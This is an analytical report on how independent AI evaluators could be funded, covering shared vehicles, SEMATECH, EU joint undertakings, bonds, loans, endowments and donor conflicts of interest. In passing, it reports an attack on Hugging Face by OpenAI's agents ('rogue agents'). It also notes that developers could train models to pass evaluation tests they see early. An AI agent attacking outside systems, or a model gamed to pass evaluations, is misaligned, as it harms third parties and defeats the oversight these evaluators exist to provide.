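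The members have limited liability, meaning they are responsible for the undertaking's debts only up to the amount of their financial contributions. Suppose a vehicle running the example institute closed with $20 million in the bank and owed a cloud company $60 million. The cloud company would lose $40 million and could not recover it from the founders. However, a liquidator could normally collect any money a founder had promised but not yet paid. The cloud company might also foresee this risk and ask the founders to guarantee the contract, which would make them liable for the debt.

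Separation also protects the vehicle. If a founder went bankrupt, its creditors could take over its membership rights but could not seize the vehicle's processors. Under the EU regulation, an undertaking owns everything it produces and everything its members transfer to it.

A member of a joint undertaking can leave on six months' notice, though it stays bound by obligations the undertaking approved before then. A member that doesn't pay loses its vote, and after another six months it normally loses its membership.

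All nine undertakings close on 31 December 2031, or earlier if the EU or all the other members withdraw. They must issue their last calls for proposals by the end of 2027, or 2028 in justified cases, which leaves at least three years to finish the work. After closure, liquidators pay the debts and divide any surplus among the remaining members in proportion to their financial contributions.

The main advantage of a vehicle for a shared AI institute is that rivals can pay into a body that none of them owns outright. It could buy a $105 million cluster of processors without any developer having to host it, and each founder would know the most it could lose. The founders could also try the arrangement for a few years before deciding on something permanent. Some vehicles borrow by issuing bonds, which the next section explains. A vehicle's drawback is that it needs its own accounts, insurance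 policies and managers. To save money, the EU makes its undertakings share services such as computing, legal support and accounting.

A special-purpose vehicle does not make an evaluator independent. A developer's wholly owned subsidiary is also a separate company, but few people would trust it to evaluate its parent. Limited liability protects the founders from the institute's debts, but it does not stop them from interfering with its findings. If five developers each appointed one director, any three of them could replace the chief executive after a harsh report.

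### SEMATECH

American semiconductor and computer companies founded SEMATECH in August 1987, after Japanese rivals had taken much of their market. It was a non-profit corporation that researched better ways of making chips. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) describes a budget of about $200 million a year, of which federal, state and local governments together could provide no more than half. By July 1989 the 14 member companies had paid about $143 million and the Defense Department $142 million. A company's dues depended on its sales or purchases of semiconductors in the previous year.

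Each SEMATECH member had a seat on the board, and so did a group representing equipment suppliers. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, attended without a vote but had influence because it controlled the grant. In May 1988, DARPA signed the funding agreement only after SEMATECH promised to set clearer milestones and spend 20% of its budget on outside projects.

SEMATECH's results were respectable but fell short of its original aim of regaining world leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) projected that American companies would match Japanese equipment by then but still have higher manufacturing costs. Another GAO report in the *Federal Research* series found that American companies seemed to have stopped losing market share, but that SEMATECH's contribution was unclear.

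SEMATECH had also committed money to a factory before it fully understood the problem. In 1989 it learned that its members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, and it shifted its budget towards helping those suppliers. By 1992 it was using only about 60% of its own factory's capacity. An AI institute that bought a large cluster in its first year could make the same mistake if it later found it needed more staff or a different kind of test.

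Two SEMATECH members, LSI Logic and Micron, left in 1992, soon after the members' four-year commitment to full funding ended. When the Defense Department planned to cut its contribution, 10 of the 12 remaining members said they would not pay more to fill the gap, Tech Monitor reported. According to GAO (1995), SEMATECH intended to stop seeking certain government funding after 1996. It survived the change and later admitted foreign companies.

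GAO's first lesson from SEMATECH was that companies should lead a consortium that exists to improve their competitive position. SEMATECH was intended to let chip makers steer research towards their own needs. The lesson does not apply to AI evaluation, because a developer that steered an evaluator in this way would be choosing the tests for its own models.

Two of SEMATECH's working arrangements would also be a poor fit for an AI evaluator. About 60% of its technical staff were on loan from member companies, typically for two years. If an AI institute did the same, many of its staff would be assessing a company they were about to rejoin. SEMATECH's members also had priority access to the equipment it helped develop. AI developers with the same access to an institute's new tests could train their models to pass them.

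### The Innovative Health Initiative

The Innovative Health Initiative (IHI), one of the nine joint undertakings, funds medical research by universities, companies and hospitals. The EU planned to contribute €1.2 billion in grants, according to Science|Business. Industry would add €1 billion in kind, and other partners, such as research foundations, €200 million.

The EU has a much stronger formal position at IHI than the Defense Department had at SEMATECH. IHI's *Governing Board Rules and Procedures* (2023) give the European Commission half the votes, cast as a single block, and require a 75% majority for any decision that goes to a vote. The industry members are five trade associations. If they divide the other half equally, which is the regulation's default, each has 10%. The Commission then needs the support of three associations to win a vote, and any three can block it.

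That balance is reasonable for a research budget, where a blocked decision usually means a delay, but it would let either side of an evaluator's board stop an unwelcome investigation. IHI does bar its board members from scoring research proposals or leading projects it funds, and the board can exclude members from discussions in which they have a conflict of interest.

About 90% of what industry and its partners contribute is in kind, and roughly half of the total is staff time, according to IHI. The rest includes equipment, laboratory samples and subcontracted work. A company can count what it spends on taking part in IHI's projects and on "additional activities", which receive no money from IHI but support its aims.

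The rules for checking additional activities are weak. An independent auditor certifies the costs, but the company appoints that auditor, much as plants in Gujarat chose theirs. The regulation bars IHI and other EU bodies from auditing the costs, though IHI may check the valuation method if the certificate leaves doubts. Under a similar rule, a developer that owed the example institute $20 million could count $15 million of its own safety testing, which it might have done anyway, and pay only $5 million.

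IHI tells companies that as investors they can influence a project "from the earliest stages". That is fair for a drug company lending its scientists to a joint study. But in AI evaluation, staff decide in the earliest stages which dangers to test for, and a developer should not be able to buy influence over that decision.

In-kind contributions can also fall far short of what was promised. EU auditors found that private members of another joint undertaking, for high-performance computing, had contributed €18.4 million of the €420 million they had promised for one programme, or about 4%, according to Science|Business. ERA Portal Austria (2025) says the auditors later warned, in their report on 2024, that this undertaking and one for global health would struggle to reach their current targets.

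Some of IHI's own projects look healthier. EFPIA, the drug industry association and an IHI member, reports that the UNIFIED project will receive €12.6 million from the EU, €9.7 million from industry and €3.9 million from other partners, so industry and the other partners together will contribute slightly more than the EU. These amounts are commitments, however, and it is too early to judge most of IHI's work by its medical results.

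### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the closest of the three cases to AI evaluation, but by far the smallest. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, launched it in October 2023 with the philanthropic funders Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Together they provided a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. That amount would fund the example institute for about five weeks.

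The fund gives grants to researchers, including those who develop evaluations, and does not test models itself. It is unclear whether it has ever been a separate legal entity. It may be money that another organisation holds for a stated purpose, which would make it closer to a restricted account than to a special-purpose vehicle. It is also unclear whether donors have a formal vote on grants.

At first, the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered the fund instead of the developers, with advice from outside experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's launch announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The separation was not complete, because Meridian planned to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies, according to its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023).

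In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum announced a second group of grantees that December. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says they were chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research.

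The fund therefore passed from an outside manager to the developers' own industry body in less than two years. Meridian's closure explains the change, and there is no sign that the change has affected any grant. But an arrangement that depends on one outside contractor ends if that contractor closes. Tech Policy Press cited Meridian's management as a precedent for a much larger evaluation fund. Its founders could name a reserve manager at the start and exclude any donor-controlled body from the role.

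### When rivals pool their money

Developers that share a vehicle have a reason to meet regularly, which creates a risk under competition law. They could exchange prices or release dates, agree to delay their models, or jointly refuse to work with a strict evaluator. They could also design tests that are too expensive for a smaller rival. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. A business harmed by an illegal agreement can normally recover three times its loss.

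Joint research still requires rivals to share some information. GAO reports that SEMATECH's members discussed manufacturing problems and often found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets. AI developers might learn as much by comparing how their safeguards fail.

In 1984, Congress passed a law to protect joint research. In 1989, when manufacturers wanted a similar consortium for high-definition television, a Commerce Department official told GAO that relaxing the ban on joint production might help them more than federal money. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

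The Act protects a qualifying venture in two ways. First, courts must weigh its actual effects on competition before finding it illegal. Second, if the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who successfully sues over the activities in the notice can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and costs. A customer that proved a loss of $50 million would then collect roughly that amount instead of $150 million.

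The Act does not make developers immune from antitrust law. It excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs and marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require, and most agreements about how members sell their own products. Joint work on new tests would probably qualify as research, but a joint promise to withhold models until the institute approved them might not. The Act also doesn't apply abroad, so developers would need to satisfy European and British competition law separately.

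Limited liability would not protect the founders here, because a plaintiff could sue them for their own conduct. A better precaution is an outside manager who collects the money, keeps each developer's plans from the others and has a competition lawyer attend every members' meeting.

### Five members and one departure

Suppose five developers set up a vehicle to run the example institute, and each agrees to pay $20 million a year for five years. One developer pays for the first year and gives notice at the start of the second. The table shows the effect of different exit terms if nobody replaces the lost money. The third row uses SEMATECH's terms.

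| Exit terms | What the departing member still pays | Institute's income over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year promise | $0 | $420 million |
| Six months' notice | $10 million | $430 million |
| Four-year commitment, then two years' notice to leave | $60 million | $480 million |
| Binding five-year commitment | $80 million | $500 million |

If the promise is year-to-year, the institute has $80 million to spend in its second year. It can't easily reduce its $15 million bill for premises and security, so it would have to cut staff and computing by about 24%. The other four members could restore the budget by paying $25 million each, but most of SEMATECH's members refused a similar request. If the commitment is binding, the institute can carry on as planned and has four years to find another member.

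Funding terms matter even if no member leaves, because they change the institute's expected loss from an adverse finding. If such a finding in the first year made one member 50 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss would be $40 million if that member had only promised funding year to year. If a binding contract reduced the added chance of losing the money to 2 percentage points, the expected loss would be $1.6 million.

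A binding promise to pay the vehicle is useful only if its directors are willing to enforce it. They might have to sue a company that appointed one of them, and if one of five friendly developers stopped paying, the other four might prefer to let it leave without a dispute. The members could avoid this by having a bank guarantee their payments, or by placing the money with an independent trustee at the start. The contract should also state that dissatisfaction with a report is no reason to withhold payment.

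Binding commitments also shift the pressure to the final year, when members decide whether to renew. If each renewal is worth $100 million, a finding that makes one member 50 percentage points less likely to renew reduces expected funding by $50 million. If it has the same effect on all five members, the expected loss is $250 million. The vehicle could reduce this peak by staggering the commitments so that only one ends each year, though members with longer contracts might still remember the finding when they decide whether to renew.

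### Conflicts of interest inside the vehicle

Developers that found a vehicle and control its board have a conflict of interest whenever the board discusses an evaluation report. Recusing the developer under evaluation would not solve this, because the other founders are its competitors and may gain from a damaging finding. It would be safer to limit the members' board to money and property, and to give decisions about evaluations to people no developer can dismiss.

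Outsiders may not know who controls a vehicle. A developer could own a testing centre with a neutral name through a holding company. At IHI, trade associations hold the seats, so a record of the votes would not identify the drug companies they represent. The EU regulation requires private members to report takeovers and other important changes in ownership, and the board can then end a company's membership without giving that company a vote. An AI vehicle could adopt the same rule and publish the ultimate owner of each member.

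The source of the money can be just as hard to see. GAO found that the government reimbursed some of SEMATECH's members for part of their dues as indirect costs, so public money covered some of what looked like the private share. If companies contributed $100 million of a $200 million budget and were reimbursed $10 million, the public share would be 55% rather than 50%.

A fixed end date gives the vehicle's managers a reason to please whoever decides on an extension. Clear renewal criteria would help, but GAO complained in 1992 that nobody had set any for SEMATECH's public funding. SEMATECH's officials suggested that the government continue paying until one of the largest members withdrew because it no longer benefited enough. That rule would be dangerous for an evaluator, because a large developer that disliked a report could leave and end the government's funding as well as its own.

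The founders may also gain from closing the vehicle. Under a rule like the EU's, if the example institute had $50 million left after paying its debts, five equal members would receive $10 million each. They might value its unpublished tests and confidential records of rivals' models far more than the cash. American charities must leave their remaining assets to charitable purposes, but the recipient could be another body the same developers control. The founding documents should name an independent organisation to receive the tests and equipment, and require the liquidator to destroy each developer's confidential records or return them only to that developer.

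## Loans and bonds

A loan lets an institute spend money before its funders provide it. The institute still needs funders, because it must later repay the lender, with interest, from its ordinary income. If the example institute borrowed $100 million to run for a year, it would later need more than $100 million to repay the loan. Until then, it would have to satisfy the lender as well as its funders.

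An institute needs a legal identity of its own to borrow, which the AI Security Institute lacks.

### Kinds of debt

A commercial loan usually comes from a bank, which charges interest and may take a claim on a building or other property in case the borrower fails to pay. Banks want to see steady income, so an evaluator that relies on one-year grants would probably pay a high rate or get no loan.

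A government advance is public money that covers an organisation's costs until its own income begins. It may be interest-free, but a public agency normally needs legal authority to provide it.

A programme-related investment is a loan or other investment that a foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose rather than for profit. American foundations must normally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and they can count these investments towards that total. If a foundation lent the example institute $150 million for ten years at 2% instead of 6%, the annual payment would fall from $20.4 million to $16.7 million. The saving is in effect a gift of $3.7 million a year, and an institute that hoped for another such loan would have a reason to please the foundation.

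A bond is a loan that the borrower divides into parts and sells to many investors, who can resell them. Governments and companies often repay bonds from general income. Investors in a bond backed by pledges rely instead on funders' binding promises to pay the borrower in future years.

### How vaccine bonds work

The best-known borrower of this kind is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity that raises money for Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries. IFFIm has no employees, so Gavi runs its administration and the World Bank manages its money.

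1. A government signs a legally binding agreement to pay a fixed sum every year, often for 15 to 20 years.
2. IFFIm sells bonds to investors on the strength of these agreements. Its recent bonds run for three to five years.
3. IFFIm passes cash to Gavi, which can buy vaccines years before the governments' payments arrive.
4. As the payments come in, IFFIm uses them to pay interest and repay bondholders. Many bonds fall due before the pledges do, so it also sells new bonds to repay old ones.

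*The International Finance Facility for Immunisation* (Crocker-Buque and Mounier-Jack, 2016) illustrates this with a government that promises $20 million a year for 20 years, which lets IFFIm sell $400 million of bonds at once. The example leaves out interest. At 4% a year, the promised payments are worth about $272 million today. IFFIm also borrows against only part of its pledges, to protect bondholders if some of the money doesn't arrive. According to IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*, the limit at the end of 2025 was 76.2%, so IFFIm could borrow about $207 million in this example. Gavi would receive the rest later.

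Governments have pledged about $9.7 billion, payable through 2037, and bonds have raised $11.3 billion since 2006 (IFFIm, 2026). Much of the bond money repaid earlier bonds, so a smaller amount, $6.6 billion according to Gavi's *IFFIm Board Chair Report* (2026), reached vaccine programmes. In 2025, IFFIm received $516 million from governments and $655 million from new bonds. It repaid $869 million to bondholders, paid $89 million in interest and gave Gavi $440 million.

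IFFIm borrows cheaply because its donors are governments. On average, its bonds have cost 0.36 percentage points more than a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, compared with 0.26 points for the donors' own borrowing. In April 2026 it sold $1 billion of five-year bonds paying 4% a year, and investors offered to buy almost four times that amount. A group of AI developers would probably pay higher interest, since lenders would have to consider whether each company would still exist in 20 years.

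### Whether the bonds were worth their cost

Critics of IFFIm mainly object that too much aid goes to investors and financial firms. From 2006 to 2019 it paid bondholders $879 million in interest and spent another $57 million on bond issues and professional services. Together these costs equalled 30% of what donors had paid in. *Blended finance to the rescue?* (2025), which examines vaccine bonds and two similar instruments, concludes that they tend to be expensive and that their benefits to poorer countries and public donors remain unclear.

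Governments could instead have borrowed the money themselves and given it to Gavi immediately. They would still have paid interest, so the fair measure of waste is the extra cost of borrowing through IFFIm. By IFFIm's own figures, the difference is 0.1 percentage points, or about $2.8 million a year on $2.8 billion of bonds, before fees. That is much less than one would infer from the critics' total. IFFIm must also hold enough cash to cover a year of payments to bondholders, $1.1 billion at the end of 2025, and Gavi can't spend that cash.

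The benefit of early money is also temporary. IFFIm gave Gavi $2.2 billion between 2006 and 2011, far more than donors had paid in by then. But by the end of 2019, donors had paid $3.1 billion and Gavi had received only $2.9 billion. Early spending could still be worthwhile for vaccines, because a larger budget ten years later cannot help a child who has already died of measles. An AI institute could make a similar case if it expected the most serious risks to arrive soon, but it would need another source of money for later years.

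For an evaluator, the binding pledges may be more valuable than the bonds, because they make it hard for a funder to withdraw. The United States, which had made no such pledge, withdrew its ordinary support for Gavi in 2025. IFFIm's donors may reduce their payments if countries that Gavi supports fall far behind on debts to the International Monetary Fund, but nothing Gavi publishes about a vaccine triggers that exception. An AI institute could accept similar exceptions, provided its findings could not trigger them. It could also avoid interest by holding binding pledges without borrowing against them.

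Funders may resist this commitment. In January 2015 Gavi asked donors for $1 billion through IFFIm and got $252 million, though it received all of the $7.5 billion it requested in direct donations. Crocker-Buque and Mounier-Jack interviewed 33 people connected with the facility, and government participants said they preferred not to be locked into multi-year commitments.

### The accounting board's advance and CERN's loan

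The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 authorised the US Treasury to advance the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) enough money to cover its expenses in its first financial year. The advance was to come from unspent funds that Congress had already given the Securities and Exchange Commission.

More than a year passed before the levy began. The board adopted its 2003 budget in April 2003, and the SEC approved the budget and the fee rules on 1 August. The PCAOB (2003) then began billing about 5,200 listed companies and 3,300 investment companies to support a budget of $68 million. The SEC explained in its order on the budget that the Act allowed the fee to cover "operating, capital and accrued items", so the board could recover costs from before the first bills.

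An AI levy could start in the same way. If the government lent the example institute $50 million interest-free, to be repaid over five years, the levy would have to raise $110 million a year instead of $100 million during those years. The law should fix the repayment schedule, because an institute that hoped a minister would forgive its debt would have a reason to avoid embarrassing the government.

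In December 2002 the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, agreed to lend the European physics laboratory CERN €300 million for the final phase of building the Large Hadron Collider and for instruments to record the collisions. EIB's *Large Hadron Project, CERN* (2002) puts the project's total cost at about €2.5 billion, so the loan covered about 12%. CERN's governing council had foreseen a loan when it approved the collider in 1996, according to CERN (2002). The announcement did not disclose the interest rate or the repayment schedule.

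CERN's member states still had to pay their annual contributions after the loan. Times Higher Education reported that CERN had admitted to financial trouble a year earlier and was also seeking short-term loans from commercial banks. Borrowing gave CERN time to finish the machine but moved the cost into later budgets. CERN evidently remained a reliable enough borrower, since the bank agreed in 2016 to lend it another 250 million Swiss francs towards an upgrade costing 949 million (EIB's *CERN*, 2015). The EU backed that second loan, according to EEAS's *EIB and CERN sign EU-backed loan worth 250 million CHF* (2016).

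CERN has the backing of a group of states under a treaty. Few AI evaluators could offer a lender anything comparable.

### Borrowing $150 million for a laboratory

Suppose the example institute borrows $150 million at 6% to build a secure laboratory, and repays it in ten equal annual payments. The payment is

$150 million × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁰) = $20.4 million a year

The institute pays about $204 million in all, including $54 million in interest. Interest takes up $9 million of the first payment, so the debt falls slowly at first. After five years, the institute still owes about $86 million.

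The payment takes a fifth of the institute's $100 million income. The table shows what happens if income then falls by 30%, assuming premises and security still cost $15 million a year.

| Annual amount | Income of $100m | Income of $70m | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan payment | $20.4m | $20.4m | None |
| Premises and security | $15.0m | $15.0m | None |
| Left for staff and computing | $64.6m | $34.6m | −46% |
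| Left for staff and computing without the loan | $85.0m | $55.0m | −35% |

Debt makes the loss of a funder more damaging because the institute can't cut the loan payment. Losing a funder that provides 30% of its income could force the institute to cut nearly half its spending on staff and computing. It might then have too few people to use the secure laboratory it owns.

The institute could borrow more safely by adopting safeguards like IFFIm's. It would need $20.4 million to keep a year's payments in reserve. To borrow against only 76.2% of its binding pledges, it would need pledges of about $26.7 million a year for ten years before taking the loan. A lender might demand more if the pledges came from companies.

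### Which costs suit borrowing

Borrowing suits things that last at least as long as the loan. An institute can reasonably take ten years to pay off a laboratory it will use for 30. Processors wear out sooner, so only a short loan can suit them. If the example institute borrowed $105 million at 6% for a cluster that lasted three years, and repaid the loan over those three years, it would pay about $39 million a year, compared with $35 million a year to rent similar computing. A ten-year loan would cut the payment to $14 million a year, but the institute would still owe about $80 million when the processors wore out.

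Borrowing suits an institute's start-up period once a law has guaranteed its later income. Before the law passes, a lender would be relying on a political decision, and the institute could be left with a debt and no levy to repay it.

Salaries are a poor use of debt because they recur every year. If the institute borrowed one year's $50 million staff budget and repaid it over ten years, it would pay $6.8 million annually. If it borrowed this way every year, it would eventually be repaying ten loans at once, for $68 million a year, which is more than the salaries. Crocker-Buque and Mounier-Jack similarly warn that what is built with early funding for staff and maintenance can fall apart once the money runs out.

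Open-ended research has the same problem, because nobody knows when it will end or whether it will produce income. Borrowing is easier to justify for an urgent project that someone has committed to pay for. In July 2020, IFFIm sold 2 billion Norwegian kroner of bonds, backed by Norway, to speed up funding for the vaccine research coalition CEPI during the pandemic, according to IFFIm's *Previous issuances*. An AI institute might similarly borrow to build tests for a newly discovered danger, backed by a signed government pledge, but not to fund alignment research indefinitely.

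### Lenders' conflicts of interest

A bank's loan conditions can affect an evaluator's work, even though the bank usually has no opinion on whether a model is dangerous. Suppose the laboratory loan requires the institute to have 1.25 times the annual payment left after its other costs. If income fell to $70 million, the institute would have to cut those other costs to $44.5 million, even though it could spend $49.6 million on them and still make the payment. If the institute broke the condition, the bank might be able to demand the whole debt at once. A developer that stopped funding the institute after a harsh report could therefore cause a default without being the lender.

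Some loan agreements also let a lender demand early repayment if the borrower's prospects get much worse. An institute should refuse such a clause if publishing an adverse finding, or losing a funder because of one, could trigger it.

Loan repayments can push an institute to sell services. If it sold private evaluations at a 20% profit margin, it would need $102 million in annual sales to cover the $20.4 million payment. Developers would be its most likely customers, so a loan meant to increase its capacity could make it dependent on the companies it evaluates. Donations or a levy that already covered the payment would avoid this pressure.

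A developer that lends directly to its evaluator has more power over it. The developer could let the evaluator delay a payment after a favourable report, or refuse a delay after a harsh one, and outsiders might not see either decision. A cloud company that lent to an institute could require it to keep buying the company's services until it repaid the loan. The largest cloud companies are also unlikely to be neutral lenders, because Google builds advanced models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in developers.

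A loan guarantee can also give a developer influence over an institute, even though the developer pays nothing at first. Suppose a developer promises to repay the laboratory loan if the institute cannot, which lowers the interest rate from 8% to 6% and saves the institute about $2 million a year. If the developer could withdraw the guarantee and the bank could then demand its money, the institute might have to repay $139 million at once after the first year. An irrevocable guarantee would remove that threat, but the developer could still use the prospect of guaranteeing the next loan to influence the institute.

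The World Bank has several of these roles at IFFIm. It manages IFFIm's money and is the other party to contracts that protect IFFIm from changes in interest and exchange rates. Under those contracts, the bank can demand collateral, though it has not done so, and can make IFFIm borrow less against its pledges by setting an extra margin. This margin was 12% until May 2020 and has been zero since. On the $2.1 billion of pledges that IFFIm held at the end of 2025, a 12% margin would reduce borrowing capacity by about $250 million.

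This concentration of roles is tolerable for vaccines because the World Bank does not make them and IFFIm does not evaluate the World Bank's products. An AI institute should keep the roles separate. It could borrow from a bank with no large investment in a developer, buy computing from another company, and exclude its unpublished tests and developers' confidential records from the assets the bank could seize.

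## Endowments and large gifts

An endowment is invested capital whose returns fund an organization's work each year. It appeals to evaluators mainly because the donor can't take it back. If one donor endowed the whole example institute, an adverse finding would put none of that money at risk, because the donor would have no grant to renew. No leading AI evaluator seems to have an endowment yet. Donors have made very large gifts since 2024, but usually for a few years of work, and much of the funding that evaluators hope to receive next is in shares of the companies they evaluate.

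### How much capital an endowment needs

A multi-year grant pays for a fixed period and then stops. A reserve is money that an organisation keeps for emergencies, typically enough for a few months. The managers of a spend-down fund invest it as they would an endowment, but plan to use up the capital by a chosen date. An endowment has no planned end, so its managers can spend only what the investments earn after inflation. The capital it needs is

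Capital = annual spending ÷ spending rate

At a spending rate of 4%, the example institute would need $100 million ÷ 0.04, or $2.5 billion.

That rate is sustainable if, for example, investments return 6.5% a year and prices rise by 2.5%. If the institute spent the whole 6.5%, or $162.5 million a year, its capital would stay the same in dollars but buy 39% less after 20 years. An AI evaluator's costs may also rise faster than general prices, because it competes with developers for staff. If they rose 2 percentage points faster, the sustainable rate would fall to about 2%, and the institute would need $5 billion to fund the same budget.

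After investment losses, the institute must either cut its work or risk running out of money. If the $2.5 billion fell by 30% and did not recover, 4% of what remained would be $70 million a year. The institute could phase in the cut by spending 4% of its average value over the last three years, which would give it $90 million in the first year, $80 million in the second and $70 million in the third. If it kept spending $100 million a year, the money would run out in about 31 years, even with annual returns of 4% above inflation.

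An institute with a shorter planned life is much cheaper to fund. The table assumes the same returns and spending of $100 million a year in today's money.

| Planned life | Capital needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $445 million |
| 10 years | $811 million |
| 20 years | $1.36 billion |
| 30 years | $1.73 billion |
| Permanent | $2.5 billion |

### The gifts that evaluators receive now

METR's first large institutional gift came from The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists hosted by the conference organiser TED. In 2024 the group committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, according to RAND (2024). About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could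 use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million, far more than the three estimates combined.

Even $71 million would be a small endowment. At a 4% spending rate, it would provide $2.8 million a year, enough for about six people at AVERI's cost per person. METR will therefore have to keep raising money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has also described difficulty hiring enough researchers despite the money raised.

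METR names many of its supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It does not list how much each gave, so outsiders can't calculate how much METR would lose if a particular donor left.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more since 2022, and those with a stated value total about $50.1 million. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna co-founded, provided $47.8 million of this. The latest entry, for October 2026, is $22.7 million, about a third of the $68 million over three years described in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

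Three years of funding gives Epoch some freedom, but the pressure will return when the grant is due for renewal. If a finding in the final year made another $68 million grant 50 percentage points less likely, Epoch's expected loss would be $34 million. Epoch also earns fees from developers. In 2026 it evaluated a mathematics system for Google DeepMind. It also did an audit for OpenAI of the data in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose funding Epoch had once kept secret. Epoch says that before choosing a partner, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over publishable work.

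The largest of these gifts went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

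Neither condition concerns what Resolution finds, and its announcement lists evidence that alignment is hard as a possible result. But nearly a third of the money depends on somebody's judgement of whether hiring has gone well enough. A numerical target, such as $1 million for each researcher employed on a given date, would leave a disappointed funder less room to reinterpret the condition.

Recruiting more donors may help less than it seems to. FAR.AI, another safety research organisation, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from a group that included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). All three also appear on Epoch's list. An organisation could have five funders, most of whom also support its peers, talk to the same advisers and hear the same complaints about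 it.

Coefficient Giving has become a particularly important funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. To speed up decisions, it now typically requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. This helps good projects start quickly, but it also means an evaluator's funding can depend heavily on two people's opinions.

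### Donors whose wealth is in AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The Longterm Wiki entry *Dustin Moskovitz*, from an unofficial reference site, reports that the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. The transfer is consistent with Moskovitz's reply to critics that he does not profit personally.

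The foundation may still care about the share price. Fortune (2026) values Anthropic at $965 billion. If the foundation owned 0.8% of the company, the upper limit in Forbes' estimate, a 1% fall in that valuation would reduce what it could give away by about $77 million, which is more than Epoch's whole three-year grant. A foundation that wanted to do as much good as possible could care about that loss for purely charitable reasons.

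This doesn't show that Coefficient Giving has favoured Anthropic. The funder is giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. However, OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so a donor with Anthropic shares had no financial reason to discourage that investigation. A larger grant to an organisation that had published something damaging to Anthropic would be much better evidence of the donor's restraint.

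Coefficient Giving's personal ties to Anthropic may soon matter more. Fortune reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth and that the company has filed confidentially to go public. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that it will be one of two main vehicles for the new money. A 0.26% stake in Anthropic would be enough to endow the example institute.

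The other vehicle, the OpenAI Foundation, is even more closely connected to a developer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would appoint the company's board and hold about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. If the stake fell 1% from that value, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion. Unlike Coefficient Giving, which does not run Anthropic, the foundation controls the company, so an evaluator should treat its gifts as money from OpenAI even though the two are legally separate.

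Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. In its own post, Coefficient Giving describes the amount and timing as unclear, but it is helping grantees expand now so that they can use such money later. Redwood's two-year grant will run out around when shareholders might start giving. An evaluator in that position has a reason to hope the share sales go well, even without any contact with shareholders.

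Gifts that an evaluator has already received would be fairly safe if the AI boom ended. Grantees of FTX's charitable fund had to give money back after the crypto exchange collapsed in 2022, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* relays the argument that nobody would reclaim donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares. An evaluator that had expanded expecting more gifts could still run short of money.

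METR has responded to the problem by refusing any money that employees of frontier AI companies give or direct. Barnes had earlier described a looser rule, under which METR was open to gifts from developers' employees if it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. The stricter rule is much easier to apply, since nobody has to decide who counts as senior. It probably has a gap, though. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund whose managers independently chose METR, the employee would not obviously have directed the gift.

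### Developers as donors to the Youth AI Safety Institute

In May 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films and apps for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products that children use. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million (Duffy, 2026, *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*). Its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the social media company Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and individual investors. The institute acknowledges on its website that some of its funders make products it tests.

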